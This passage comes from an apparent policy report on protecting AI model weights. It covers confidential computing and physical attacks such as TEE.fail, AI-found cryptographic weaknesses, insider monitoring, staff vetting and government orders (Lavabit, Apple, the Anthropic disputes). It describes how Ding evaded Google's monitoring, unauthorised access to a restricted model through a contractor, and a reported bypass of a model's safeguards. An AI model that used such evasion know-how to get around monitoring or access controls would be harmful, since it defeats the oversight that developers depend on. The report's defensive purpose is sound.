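The strongest argument against relying on hardware is that the hardware on sale can't yet do all of this. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators don't control their own memory isolation and code verification, which depend on a protected area in the host machine's main processor. If an attacker breaks the processor's protection, the accelerator's may fail too.

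Manufacturers' security promises exclude physical attacks. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated three such attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, using inexpensive equipment attached between a server's processor and its memory. In TEE.fail, the researchers extracted a key that Intel processors use to sign attestations. An attacker with that key can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one, and the researchers showed that this also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop attackers with physical access to the machine.

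An attacker therefore needs physical access to the server, which an engineer forced to log in from home cannot provide. A technician who maintains the racks can provide it, and a government can get it by seizing the building. Many AI developers rent their machines, so the technician may work for another company. Until manufacturers build accelerators that resist physical attack, confidential computing protects well against a remote administrator but poorly against anyone who controls the server room.

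Developers can't fix this by themselves, because manufacturers have to design security features into a chip years before it goes on sale. The SL5 draft urges developers to tell manufacturers what they require while a chip is still being designed. It also asks them to test a sample of accelerators on delivery, partly because anyone who can alter a chip during manufacture can install a back door that bypasses every other protection.

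### People who can reset the hardware

Hardware keys break and people lose them, so someone must be able to register a replacement, and an attacker can pressure that person instead. The company can also register a new hardware key in an engineer's name and give it to the police without her help or knowledge.

The same thing happens at each layer:

| Protection | Who can get around it |
|---|---|
| Hardware-bound login | Whoever can register a replacement device |
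| Short-lived certificates | Whoever controls the service that signs them |
| Wrapped data keys | Administrators of the hardware security module and holders of its backups |
| Attestation | Whoever approves software, and the chip's manufacturer |
| Egress limit | Whoever can replace the equipment or authorise an encrypted drive |

A developer that trusts a chip also trusts the people who hold the manufacturer's signing keys, and the courts that can give them orders. Accelerators would accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and firmware controls all the other protections, so one signed update could switch them off. *AI Security Priorities* notes that in existing systems the hardware vendor manages the keys by default. It suggests that secure weight modules may need a different arrangement, because who creates, holds and replaces those keys has serious policy implications.

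Binding keys to hardware reduces the number of people who hold something worth demanding from perhaps hundreds of engineers to a few administrators. The administrators' actions are rarer and more powerful, and are easier to put under split custody.

### When AI finds flaws in the mathematics

Hardware can keep a private key secret only if nobody can calculate it from outside. AI systems made that assumption less comfortable in 2026.

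*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two new attacks that researchers found in July using an Anthropic model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It recovers keys from a reduced version of the scheme within hours, according to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). The other is a more subtle improvement on earlier attacks against AES, the usual method for encrypting stored data, and works only on versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use.

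On 30 November Anthropic disclosed a new approach to attacking the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, US government standards for key exchange and signatures that are supposed to be safe from quantum computers. The attack would need a quantum computer, and a Cornell researcher cited in Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* thinks it would take far more computing resources than is realistic. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless described itself as "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run.

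A separate set of findings may matter more for hardware now in service. On 2 December, US agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly confirmed that their unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not named the algorithms, but they said the new post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses, which suggests that the affected algorithms are older public-key methods such as RSA or elliptic curves.

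If an attacker could work out a private key from its public key, as anyone can get from 9 to 5 in the toy example, they would not need the engineer. They could sign her login challenges without her device. They could also forge an attestation to make the key service release the data key to their own machine, or sign a program that copies out the weights.

A hardware security module usually wraps the data key with AES, and no one has announced a practical attack on full AES. But the key service typically uses a public-key method to send the data key to the machine that needs it. A state could record that message today, steal the encrypted weights, and decrypt both once it can break that method. CBS News quotes the US National Security Agency as warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data for this purpose. Changing the key later doesn't protect copies they already have, although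 a stolen model loses much of its value as newer ones appear.

Replacing the vulnerable cryptography is fairly easy for logins, because a company can buy new hardware keys and register them within weeks. It is harder for accelerators, because the key that checks their firmware is often fixed in the silicon to prevent administrators from tampering with it, which also prevents owners from replacing it. Some machines will therefore need to be replaced. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA has told operators of those systems to prioritize firmware signatures and built-in hardware keys, which may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase.

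From 1 January 2027, new equipment for those government systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. The rule doesn't bind AI developers generally, but OpenAI and Anthropic plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027. A developer that orders chips now could ask for hybrid signatures, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Free Press Journal reports that Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, recommends hybrids for the wider migration.

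Shamir's method of dividing a key is unaffected, because its secrecy doesn't depend on a calculation being too hard for an attacker. But threshold signing produces ordinary signatures, so anyone who learns to forge those can sign without the custodians.

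## The case for choosing, limiting and watching the people with access

Even when a developer splits access and binds keys to hardware, a few people still have unusual power, such as the administrators who register replacement keys and approve software. Insider-risk specialists argue that the developer's security therefore depends on how many such people there are, how reliable they are, and whether anyone would notice if one misused their access.

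Limiting the number of people with access helps against every kind of pressure, because an engineer can't give away access she doesn't have. Vetting helps more against bribery than against court orders. A background check may screen out someone likely to take a bribe, but the most conscientious engineers are also the most likely to obey a court order.

### Giving people only the access they need

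Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program gets only the permissions their work requires. An engineer who maintains the software that schedules training jobs might be able to start and stop jobs but not open the folder where the jobs save checkpoints. Someone who forces her to log in can then interrupt a training run but can't copy the model.

Permissions tend to pile up because people change teams and keep their old access, and managers open a folder to a whole department when one person needs it. A company has to review permissions regularly and remove the ones nobody uses.

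Even a permission that an engineer needs doesn't have to be permanent. If the company grants access per task, she might, for example, ask to open one checkpoint folder for two hours and give a reason. A colleague or an automated rule approves the request, and the permission expires by itself.

Suppose 40 engineers each need the checkpoints for two hours a week. With standing access, meaning permission that is always on, they have a total of 40 × 168 = 6,720 hours of access a week. Per-task access, meaning permission that lasts only as long as the task, cuts that to 80 hours. If an attacker seizes one of these engineers and her laptop at a random moment, the chance that her account can already open the checkpoints falls from 100 percent to about 1.2 percent (2 in 168).

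The attacker can still make her file a request, but she then has to invent a reason, and a colleague can question it. If an automated rule approves everything her team asks for, though, per-task access adds little beyond a better record.

### Watching how people use their access

Companies log who opened which file, when, and from which machine. They need to send these logs to a system that the monitored administrators can't alter. Monitoring software then searches for behaviour that is unusual for the person or the job.

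According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, Google monitors its employees by collecting badge swipes, login records and network addresses in one database, which software and analysts check for signs of misuse. The system is meant to alert the security team if, for example, an employee's badge opens a door in California while her account logs in from another country. Google also automatically limits what staff can reach on its network while they are in certain countries, including China.

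The volume of data makes thefts hard to find. Google's software for tracking transfers from company devices records six million events a day, according to testimony reported by The Wire China, a business magazine. If an alarm wrongly flagged one harmless event in 100,000, investigators would get 60 false alarms a day, or almost 22,000 a year. A thief who uploaded files on ten days that year would be easy to miss, even if the alarm caught every upload.

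Least privilege makes monitoring more useful. If only 50 people can reach the weights and they generate 1,000 events a day, the company can use a far more sensitive alarm. One that wrongly flags 1 event in 100 would produce ten false alarms a day, few enough for someone to phone each person and ask what they were doing.

### Five levels of staff

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on how close the job comes to the weights and critical systems. Developers would review each job's level at least once a year.

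Staff at every level would fill in a disclosure form modelled on Standard Form 86, the questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. The government's version asks about foreign relatives and contacts, debts, past addresses and criminal record. The higher levels add further checks and duties:

| Level | Checks and monitoring | What staff agree to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
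| 3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and her referees | Giving notice of travel, following dual authorisation |
| 5 (weight custodians) | Interviews, intensive monitoring of work on protected systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

Developers would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. They would also rescreen anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose behaviour raises concern. A team from security, human resources and legal would assess warning signs and could suspend a person's access.

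Some of these duties would help an engineer under pressure. If she gives notice of a trip, her employer can switch off her access before she reaches the border. If she reports that a stranger has been asking about her work, security staff may be able to step in before the stranger makes a threat.

Both duties depend on the engineer's honesty and on what she expects to happen if she reports. If the police have visited her parents and she thinks reporting the visit will end her career, she will keep quiet. A company that wants to hear about such visits could promise to move her to less sensitive work without cutting her pay.

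### Linwei Ding

The best-documented insider case at an AI developer shows how these controls can fail together. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the indictment, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large models, not any model's weights.

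Ding copied text into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed details such as a document's author and original folder, which the monitoring software used to recognise confidential material. During the same period, without telling Google, Ding accepted a senior post at a Beijing start-up and then founded his own company in Shanghai.

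In early December 2023 Google noticed that Ding had uploaded another 66 files. An investigator questioned him by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted everything, and closed the case without discovering the earlier uploads. Ding was in China at the time, and an intern was swiping Ding's badge at the office in California. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch between the locations of his badge and his laptop.

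An outsider exposed him at the end of the month by telling Google that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access and searched his upload history. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Chhabria then sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

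Both sides have appealed. Ding is contesting his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

A ban on uploading anything from a work laptop to a personal account would probably have done the most to stop him, because it doesn't require software to recognise which documents are confidential. A more thorough first inquiry would have found the earlier uploads, which were in Google's logs.

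Least privilege might have helped too, although the two sides disagreed about how widely Google had shared the files. The indictment says only staff whose jobs related to the trade secrets could open them. Ding's lawyers said over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

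Rescreening might have missed him. His main series of uploads lasted less than a year, so it could have fallen between two checks even on the SL5 draft's strictest schedule.

Ding's method wouldn't work for stealing weights, because a notes application can't hold terabytes of numbers. Know-how is harder to contain because, as a later RAND report on protecting research insights points out, it exists in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Split keys and egress limits do little to prevent such leaks, so protecting know-how depends more on choosing and monitoring staff.

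### A departing engineer, a recorder and a contractor

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleges that he copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, shortly before resigning to join OpenAI, and that he had sold about $7 million of company shares. xAI says it found the copying in its security logs about two weeks after he resigned, and that he admitted it when questioned. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Her order was a precaution while the lawsuit continued, and it did not decide whether he had taken anything.

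If xAI's account is right, its logs revealed the copying too late to stop it, and cutting off the employee's access when he resigned would also have been too late. A system that blocked large transfers to personal storage could have stopped the copying as it happened.

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with illegally intercepting conversations. They allege he hid a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in a room where executives met and briefed government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's security team found the device on 30 September, and the company says it used its own AI to identify who planted it.

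Prosecutors say camera footage also linked Alfozan to the room, and that security staff found a second recorder in a bag with his wallet, according to Dnews, a Greek news site citing the BBC. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted. His lawyer denies any foreign plot. OpenAI has fired him and says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

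Regularly searching the room and limiting who can enter it would help against a hidden microphone, but tighter permissions on the training cluster would not. Prosecutors also say that Alfozan asked an AI chatbot how to build and hide the recorder. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that developers log staff prompts to internal models and the responses, mainly to enforce export controls. Such logs might also reveal a plan like this one, but only if the employee used a company model.

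In April 2026, a group of outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations because it was good at finding software flaws. They got in partly through one member's job at an Anthropic contractor. Bloomberg revealed the breach, and Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems. Reports described the group using the model, which is much less serious than copying its weights, and mentioned no criminal charges.

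Contractors need the same limits as employees. A developer could give each contractor an account that works only from an approved device and gives access only to the models needed for the job. It could also monitor those accounts itself instead of relying on the supplier to do it.

### The cases nobody has found

These four cases are a biased sample, because they include only people who came to someone's attention. Ding copied files for a year without Google noticing, then advertised his Google experience on a stage in Beijing. An employee working for an intelligence service would have good reason to avoid publicity. A developer therefore can't infer from these cases how common insider theft is, or whether insiders usually take documents rather than weights.

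Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone forced an employee to reveal a password in any of the four. Such cases may be rare, but they would also be unusually hard to detect, because the login would look normal and a secrecy order might keep the employee from reporting it.

The cases provide more evidence about detection. xAI says it found Li through its logs. Google's monitoring detected only a small part of what Ding took, and its investigator accepted his explanation. Alfozan's alleged recorder was found in a room, and Google learned about Ding's company from an outsider. A developer that relied on software alone would probably have missed some of this.

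### Should nationality count?

In March 2026 the Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic was a greater security risk because it employed many foreign nationals, including many from China. It said the danger would grow if they complied with China's National Intelligence Law. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of Claude, and Anthropic had sued.

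An Anthropic executive replied in a sworn statement that its staff had gone through US government security vetting. He added that, as far as he knew, Anthropic was the only AI company whose security-cleared employees had built models for classified systems.

His reply addresses only part of the Pentagon's point. The US government rarely gives foreign citizens access to classified information, so clearances reveal little about the Chinese citizens who may work on Anthropic's other models. The judge temporarily blocked the supply-chain label later that month, but for other reasons.

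In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models worldwide, and its foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the order on 30 June. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models altogether.

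People who favour limits by nationality can point out that a Chinese citizen with family at home has little protection if officials there demand her help. Citizenship is also easy to check, unlike debts or friendships, which an employee can hide.

Officials put pressure on people through their relatives, property and need to travel, and a passport is only a rough guide to who is exposed. An American citizen whose parents live in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California. A ban on Chinese staff would also do nothing about a Russian agent or a local blackmailer, and a foreign intelligence service that knew about the ban would look for recruits with other passports.

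Nationality can be a poor test even if it carries some information about risk. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, of whom 300 are Chinese citizens. One of the 300 is under pressure from a foreign state, and so is one of the other 700. The Chinese citizens are more than twice as likely as the others to be under pressure. But if the company bars all 300, it loses 299 engineers who are not under pressure in order to remove one who is, and the other one keeps their access.

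The loss of talent could be large. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Thirty-eight percent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China.

Ding's case supports neither side very well. He was a Chinese citizen, but Judge Chhabria found no sign that he meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. Limits based on US export rules would not have covered him. Those rules treat permanent residents like citizens, and he became a permanent resident in 2021, before the uploads began, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

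American law also limits what a company can do on its own. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 workers from discriminating by national origin. A separate immigration statute forbids most employers from favoring one citizenship status over another when they hire or fire, but this protection doesn't cover people on temporary work visas. Both laws make exceptions for certain government national security requirements. A developer may therefore have to turn someone away under a government order, but it could break the law if it chose on its own to ban Chinese-born engineers.

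Just Security recommends looking at contacts and conduct instead. US arms-export rules already offer a model. Under them, nationality alone doesn't bar an employee from controlled data in certain cases, and companies must look for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with government agents.

Most staff would need only checks of their immigration status and government watch lists. People who use unreleased models would get a closer review, and the few who can move weights would get the closest.

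This approach is fairer and probably more accurate, provided that the company asks everyone the same questions. But if an engineer needs export-controlled technology, the law may still require her employer to apply for a licence for her and keep her away from that work while it waits. The government's policy is to refuse licences that would give Chinese citizens access to military technology.

### How well can a private company vet its staff?

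Vetting is weakest against the attackers that the SL5 draft is meant to stop. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels as the best that private companies can feasibly do, but they leave open whether that is good enough. They also haven't settled how to screen foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices to the same standard.

A company can interview an engineer's former manager, but it can't search intelligence files or ask a foreign police force about her. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. California gives job applicants the right to request a copy of certain background reports. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that this right can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment of herself.

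The government could do some of the vetting. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 listed help with vetting among the ways that US security agencies could support AI companies. Just Security suggests that agencies keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access.

Government vetting has its own failures. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two lie-detector tests while he was spying. Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance when he copied files from the NSA. An engineer with a clean record could also be coerced later, for example by someone who arrests the engineer's brother.

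Background-check files are themselves a risk, because a blackmailer could learn from a completed disclosure form where an employee's relatives live, how much she owes and what she would rather keep private. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, and American officials blamed China. An AI company that collects similar forms should keep only what it needs and guard it almost as carefully as the weights.

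These weaknesses are a reason to vet a few people thoroughly and keep the other controls in place. Vetting that catches half of the unsuitable applicants is useful when filling ten sensitive jobs, but if 500 people can copy the weights, it could still leave several unsuitable people among them.

### Trust and whistleblowers

Close monitoring can also damage the relationships it depends on. Engineers who feel that their employer suspects them may leave or stop telling the security team about mistakes. Colleagues are often the first to notice that someone is frightened or in debt, and they are less likely to mention it if they expect the company to punish that person.

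Screening and monitoring staff can also threaten whistleblowers. NIST's guidance on insider threats says that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. An analyst may see the same signs in an engineer who keeps objecting that a model is unsafe. A rule requiring staff to report foreign contacts could also cover a conversation with a foreign journalist or regulator.

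NIST recognises that using personnel records in this way raises serious privacy concerns, and says lawyers should be involved. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois would allow. Since January 2026, California has also protected employees of large frontier developers who report certain catastrophic risks. It requires those developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, but the channel offers little anonymity if the security team can see who opened the reporting page.

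A developer can avoid much of this conflict by monitoring systems more closely than people. It can log every command that accesses the weights without reading private messages, and keep the security team out of the channel staff use to report concerns. Someone who wants to warn the public about a dangerous model may need test results or internal emails, but does not need to copy the weights.

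## The case that orders must be met by the company and the state

A court can order a developer to produce its model weights without knowing which employees share the key. The company can then tell its key custodians to approve the export, its software team to sign the program that copies the files, and its technicians to replace the equipment that limits outbound data. A developer normally keeps the power to do this, however well it vets its staff, splits its keys and seals its chips, because it has to be able to move and change its own models.

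On this view, protecting individual engineers is worthwhile but mostly shifts the demand to the company. The outcome then depends on the company's lawyers, what it can hand over, and whether any government supports it. Most experience with such demands so far comes from companies that held keys to their customers' data.

### Lavabit's keys

Lavabit was a small American email provider that Ladar Levison owned and ran. In June 2013 the FBI obtained a court order to record one customer's metadata, such as the addresses and times of emails, but not their contents. The customer was presumably Edward Snowden, according to Just Security.

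*In re: Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), the appeals court's opinion in the case, explains why the order led to a dispute over keys. Lavabit protected the traffic of more than 400,000 customers with only five private keys, one for each type of mail connection. Anyone with those keys could read all customers' traffic as it passed or impersonate Lavabit's servers.

Levison refused to comply, then ignored the FBI for eleven days. In mid-July he offered to collect the metadata himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days, or daily for another $1,500. The government wanted the data in real time and would have had no way to check what he gave it, so it rejected the offer and got a warrant for the keys. Levison let agents install their recording device, but it couldn't pick out one customer's messages from the encrypted traffic.

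On 1 August the trial judge ordered Lavabit to surrender the keys by the next day. He accepted that the government would not collect other customers' data, even though the keys would make that possible. Levison handed over an 11-page printout in tiny, largely illegible type. The judge then imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until he supplied the keys in a usable form. Levison did so two days later and shut the company down.

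In April 2014 the appeals court upheld the contempt ruling without deciding whether the government can force a company to give up a key that protects all its customers, because Lavabit had not challenged the trial court's legal authority when it had the chance. Levison, who had no lawyer at the first hearing, had objected only that handing over the keys would compromise all his customers' communications. The appeals court treated this as a statement of personal preference.

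An AI developer would have better lawyers than Lavabit did, but those lawyers would need to understand its systems before an order arrived, because an objection they failed to raise at the first hearing might be lost for good. Lavabit also had no narrower alternative ready. If it had been able to extract one customer's metadata in real time, the government would have had much less reason to demand the keys.

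### Apple and the FBI

In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other decisions. Apple would have had to write a special version of its operating system that let agents try one passcode after another without the phone erasing itself.

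Apple refused, arguing that it could not reliably contain such a tool, even one built for a single phone. According to Mondaq, the FBI then bought a tool from someone else and dropped the case. The courts therefore never settled whether the Act can make a company weaken its own product.

An iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed, so the FBI needed Apple to sign the software it wanted as well as write it. In a March 2016 brief, the Justice Department suggested that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key instead, and cited the Lavabit ruling. AI developers that allow only signed programs near their weights could face a similar demand. Splitting the signing key wouldn't help, because a judge could order the company to have a program signed.

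### Britain's notice to Apple

British ministers can give a telecommunications operator a "technical capability notice", which requires it to build and maintain the means to carry out future warrants. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that a notice can require a company to be able to remove encryption it has applied, though the notice doesn't itself authorise surveillance. The company can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The company can't reveal that the notice exists without a minister's permission.

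The Home Office gave Apple a notice in January 2025. The dispute over the notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud data on the customer's own devices, so Apple can't read the data even if it receives a warrant. Computer Weekly's *Home Office 'backdoor' seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users' data* reports that, according to a tribunal document, the notice required Apple to be able to disclose iCloud data from users anywhere in the world. The document presented the notice's terms as "assumed facts", which the government had not confirmed.

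Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain in February 2025. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* suggests that this effectively satisfied the notice, while Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* (2026) reports that Apple says it never implemented the notice. Both may be right, because Apple holds the keys to ordinary British backups and can decrypt them under a warrant, but says it has not built a way into the protected ones.

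In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported that the Home Office issued a new order the next month. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

The government still refused to say whether any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected the government's argument that an answer would damage national security, and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. Keenan and Basri say that no British court or tribunal had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order in public against the government's wishes. The notice's contents remain secret, and the parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027 on whether it is lawful. Apple argues,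 among other things, that the law doesn't let ministers dictate which security features a company offers its customers.

Nobody has publicly tested whether these notices can apply to an AI developer. They are designed to give access to customers' data, so they would be an odd way to demand a company's own weights. But they show that a government can keep an order to a company secret for a long time, even when newspapers around the world have reported it.

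### Why a developer can't do what Apple did

Apple can make itself unable to comply because it doesn't need to read its customers' photos to store them. The customer's phone encrypts the photos before uploading them, so if an official demands them, Apple can hand over only encrypted data.

A developer that runs its own model has to compute with the weights. It can hide them from every individual employee, but some employees must be able to load the next version, move the model to new machines and approve the software that runs on those machines. Because they work for the company, a court can order the company to have them use those powers.

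The developer could give up some of these powers. If it wrote a finished model into secure weight modules, the proposed devices that can run a model but not release it, and destroyed every other copy, it could truthfully say that it had no way to export that model. Officials could still take the modules or tell the company to run the model for them. The company would also need readable checkpoints to train its next model, and officials could demand those.

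Courts accept inability to comply as a defence to civil contempt, but not unwillingness. Apple can often use this defence when its customers hold the encryption keys. An AI developer that can access its own model weights has to persuade a judge that the order is unlawful or too broad.

### What the US government did to Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract that ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to use its software without its consent.

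The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Biden administration had used the Act's information-gathering powers to require AI developers to report on subjects including model weights. According to the legal publication Lawfare, Hegseth was probably threatening to use the Act's main power of compulsion. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that whether such an order was legal would depend on what the government demanded. Making a company sell an existing service on different terms is a smaller step than making it retrain a model or hand over the weights.

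The government apparently dropped this threat by the end of the week and instead labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. A federal court in California blocked one label in March. It set that label aside in August because the statute covers sabotage by an "adversary", not a supplier that openly enforces its contract. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other label by two votes to one.

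According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the second statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority thought that training restrictions into Claude qualified, even without a bad motive. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. A developer that builds limits on government use into its model may lose government business under this ruling, but the ruling doesn't force it to remove those limits.

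The June export-control order was a more direct use of power over access. It barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

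The letter gave no details of the security concern, which Anthropic understood to be a way around Fable's safeguards. The company's access controls couldn't separate Americans from everyone else, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government allowed a limited set of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June, four days before it lifted the order. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, went to court.

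The public record contains no sign that any of these measures required Anthropic to hand over weights or keys. The February dispute concerned permitted uses, the supply-chain labels purchases, and the June order who could use two models. The threat to use the software without Anthropic's consent came closest, but the Pentagon may not have needed the company to send it anything, because a version of Claude was already running for government users at an outside cloud provider. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* reports that an Anthropic executive swore the company had no access to that copy or control over it.

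The June order also exposes a risk in spreading custodians across several countries. The home government can more easily shut out custodians who are abroad, even though it has a harder time compelling them. Suppose three of five custodians must approve any use of a key, and only two are Americans. If officials treated approving a request as access to the model, an order like this one would leave only those two eligible, and the company couldn't unlock its own weights.

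### Should developers turn to their own government?

Security specialists who focus on foreign intelligence services tend to think that developers can't manage without government help. The draft SL5 standard is meant to withstand operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues say that developers may need government involvement to vet staff well enough against such attackers, and name three possible routes:

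- Classified contracts could bring government security clearances for staff.
- Information sharing could let an agency warn a developer that a particular contractor works for a foreign service.
- New legal authority could permit checks that employment or privacy law now restricts.

A government can also confront another government on a company's behalf. In July 2025, British officials told the Financial Times that the Home Office would have to back down on its order to Apple because the US vice-president was annoyed. By October, the newspaper's sources said Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw the order.

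Apple needed British permission even to ask its own government for help. Two members of Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice-president, the attorney general and their staff but had barred it from discussing the details with Congress. A developer that relies on its home government for protection may therefore be unable to tell the people there who could help what has happened.

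Civil liberties groups are more worried about the home government. ACLU of Virginia's *In Re: Grand Jury Proceedings* argued that a court had no authority to demand Lavabit's keys to monitor one suspect. The EFF called the demand unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment because it put every customer's communications at risk. Both objections support limiting orders to what an investigation needs. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, adds that governments should have to give specific and credible reasons for secrecy rather than a general appeal to national security.

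Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants it to use a transparent process set out in statute. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly objects that a few officials are deciding who can use frontier models on criteria that outsiders can't see. It contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, whose published articles specify when regulators may demand information or evaluate a model. RUSI also warns that developers without shared standards have to negotiate with the government one at a time, and that a company the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse its next request.

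Courts have given companies some protection, but slowly. Apple brought its first claim in early 2025 and still has no ruling on whether ministers have the power it is challenging. The June order, by comparison, lasted 18 days. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security, and Carmichael and colleagues restated that approach even as they ruled against the government on secrecy.

Such delays would be much more harmful if a government demanded weights. A court that later finds an export order unlawful can restore access, but it can't undo what an agency has learned from a model it has copied and studied. To protect its weights, a developer would need a judge to suspend the disclosure order before the developer complied, and the law would need to allow time for that.

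A developer can accept government help with vetting without giving an agency its weights, but doing so makes it dependent on the government. If all the custodians need government clearances, the agency that grants them can disable the quorum by withdrawing them. A statute that limited the grounds for withdrawal and gave custodians a quick appeal would reduce this risk, and would probably be easier to obtain before a dispute than during one.

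### The case for staying able to obey

Law enforcement agencies object to companies making compliance impossible, because this blocks justified orders as well as abusive ones. They say end-to-end encryption hampers investigations into serious crimes, including child sexual abuse. In response to the Apple ruling, a British government spokesperson said the company had for years helped police and intelligence agencies catch criminals, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*.

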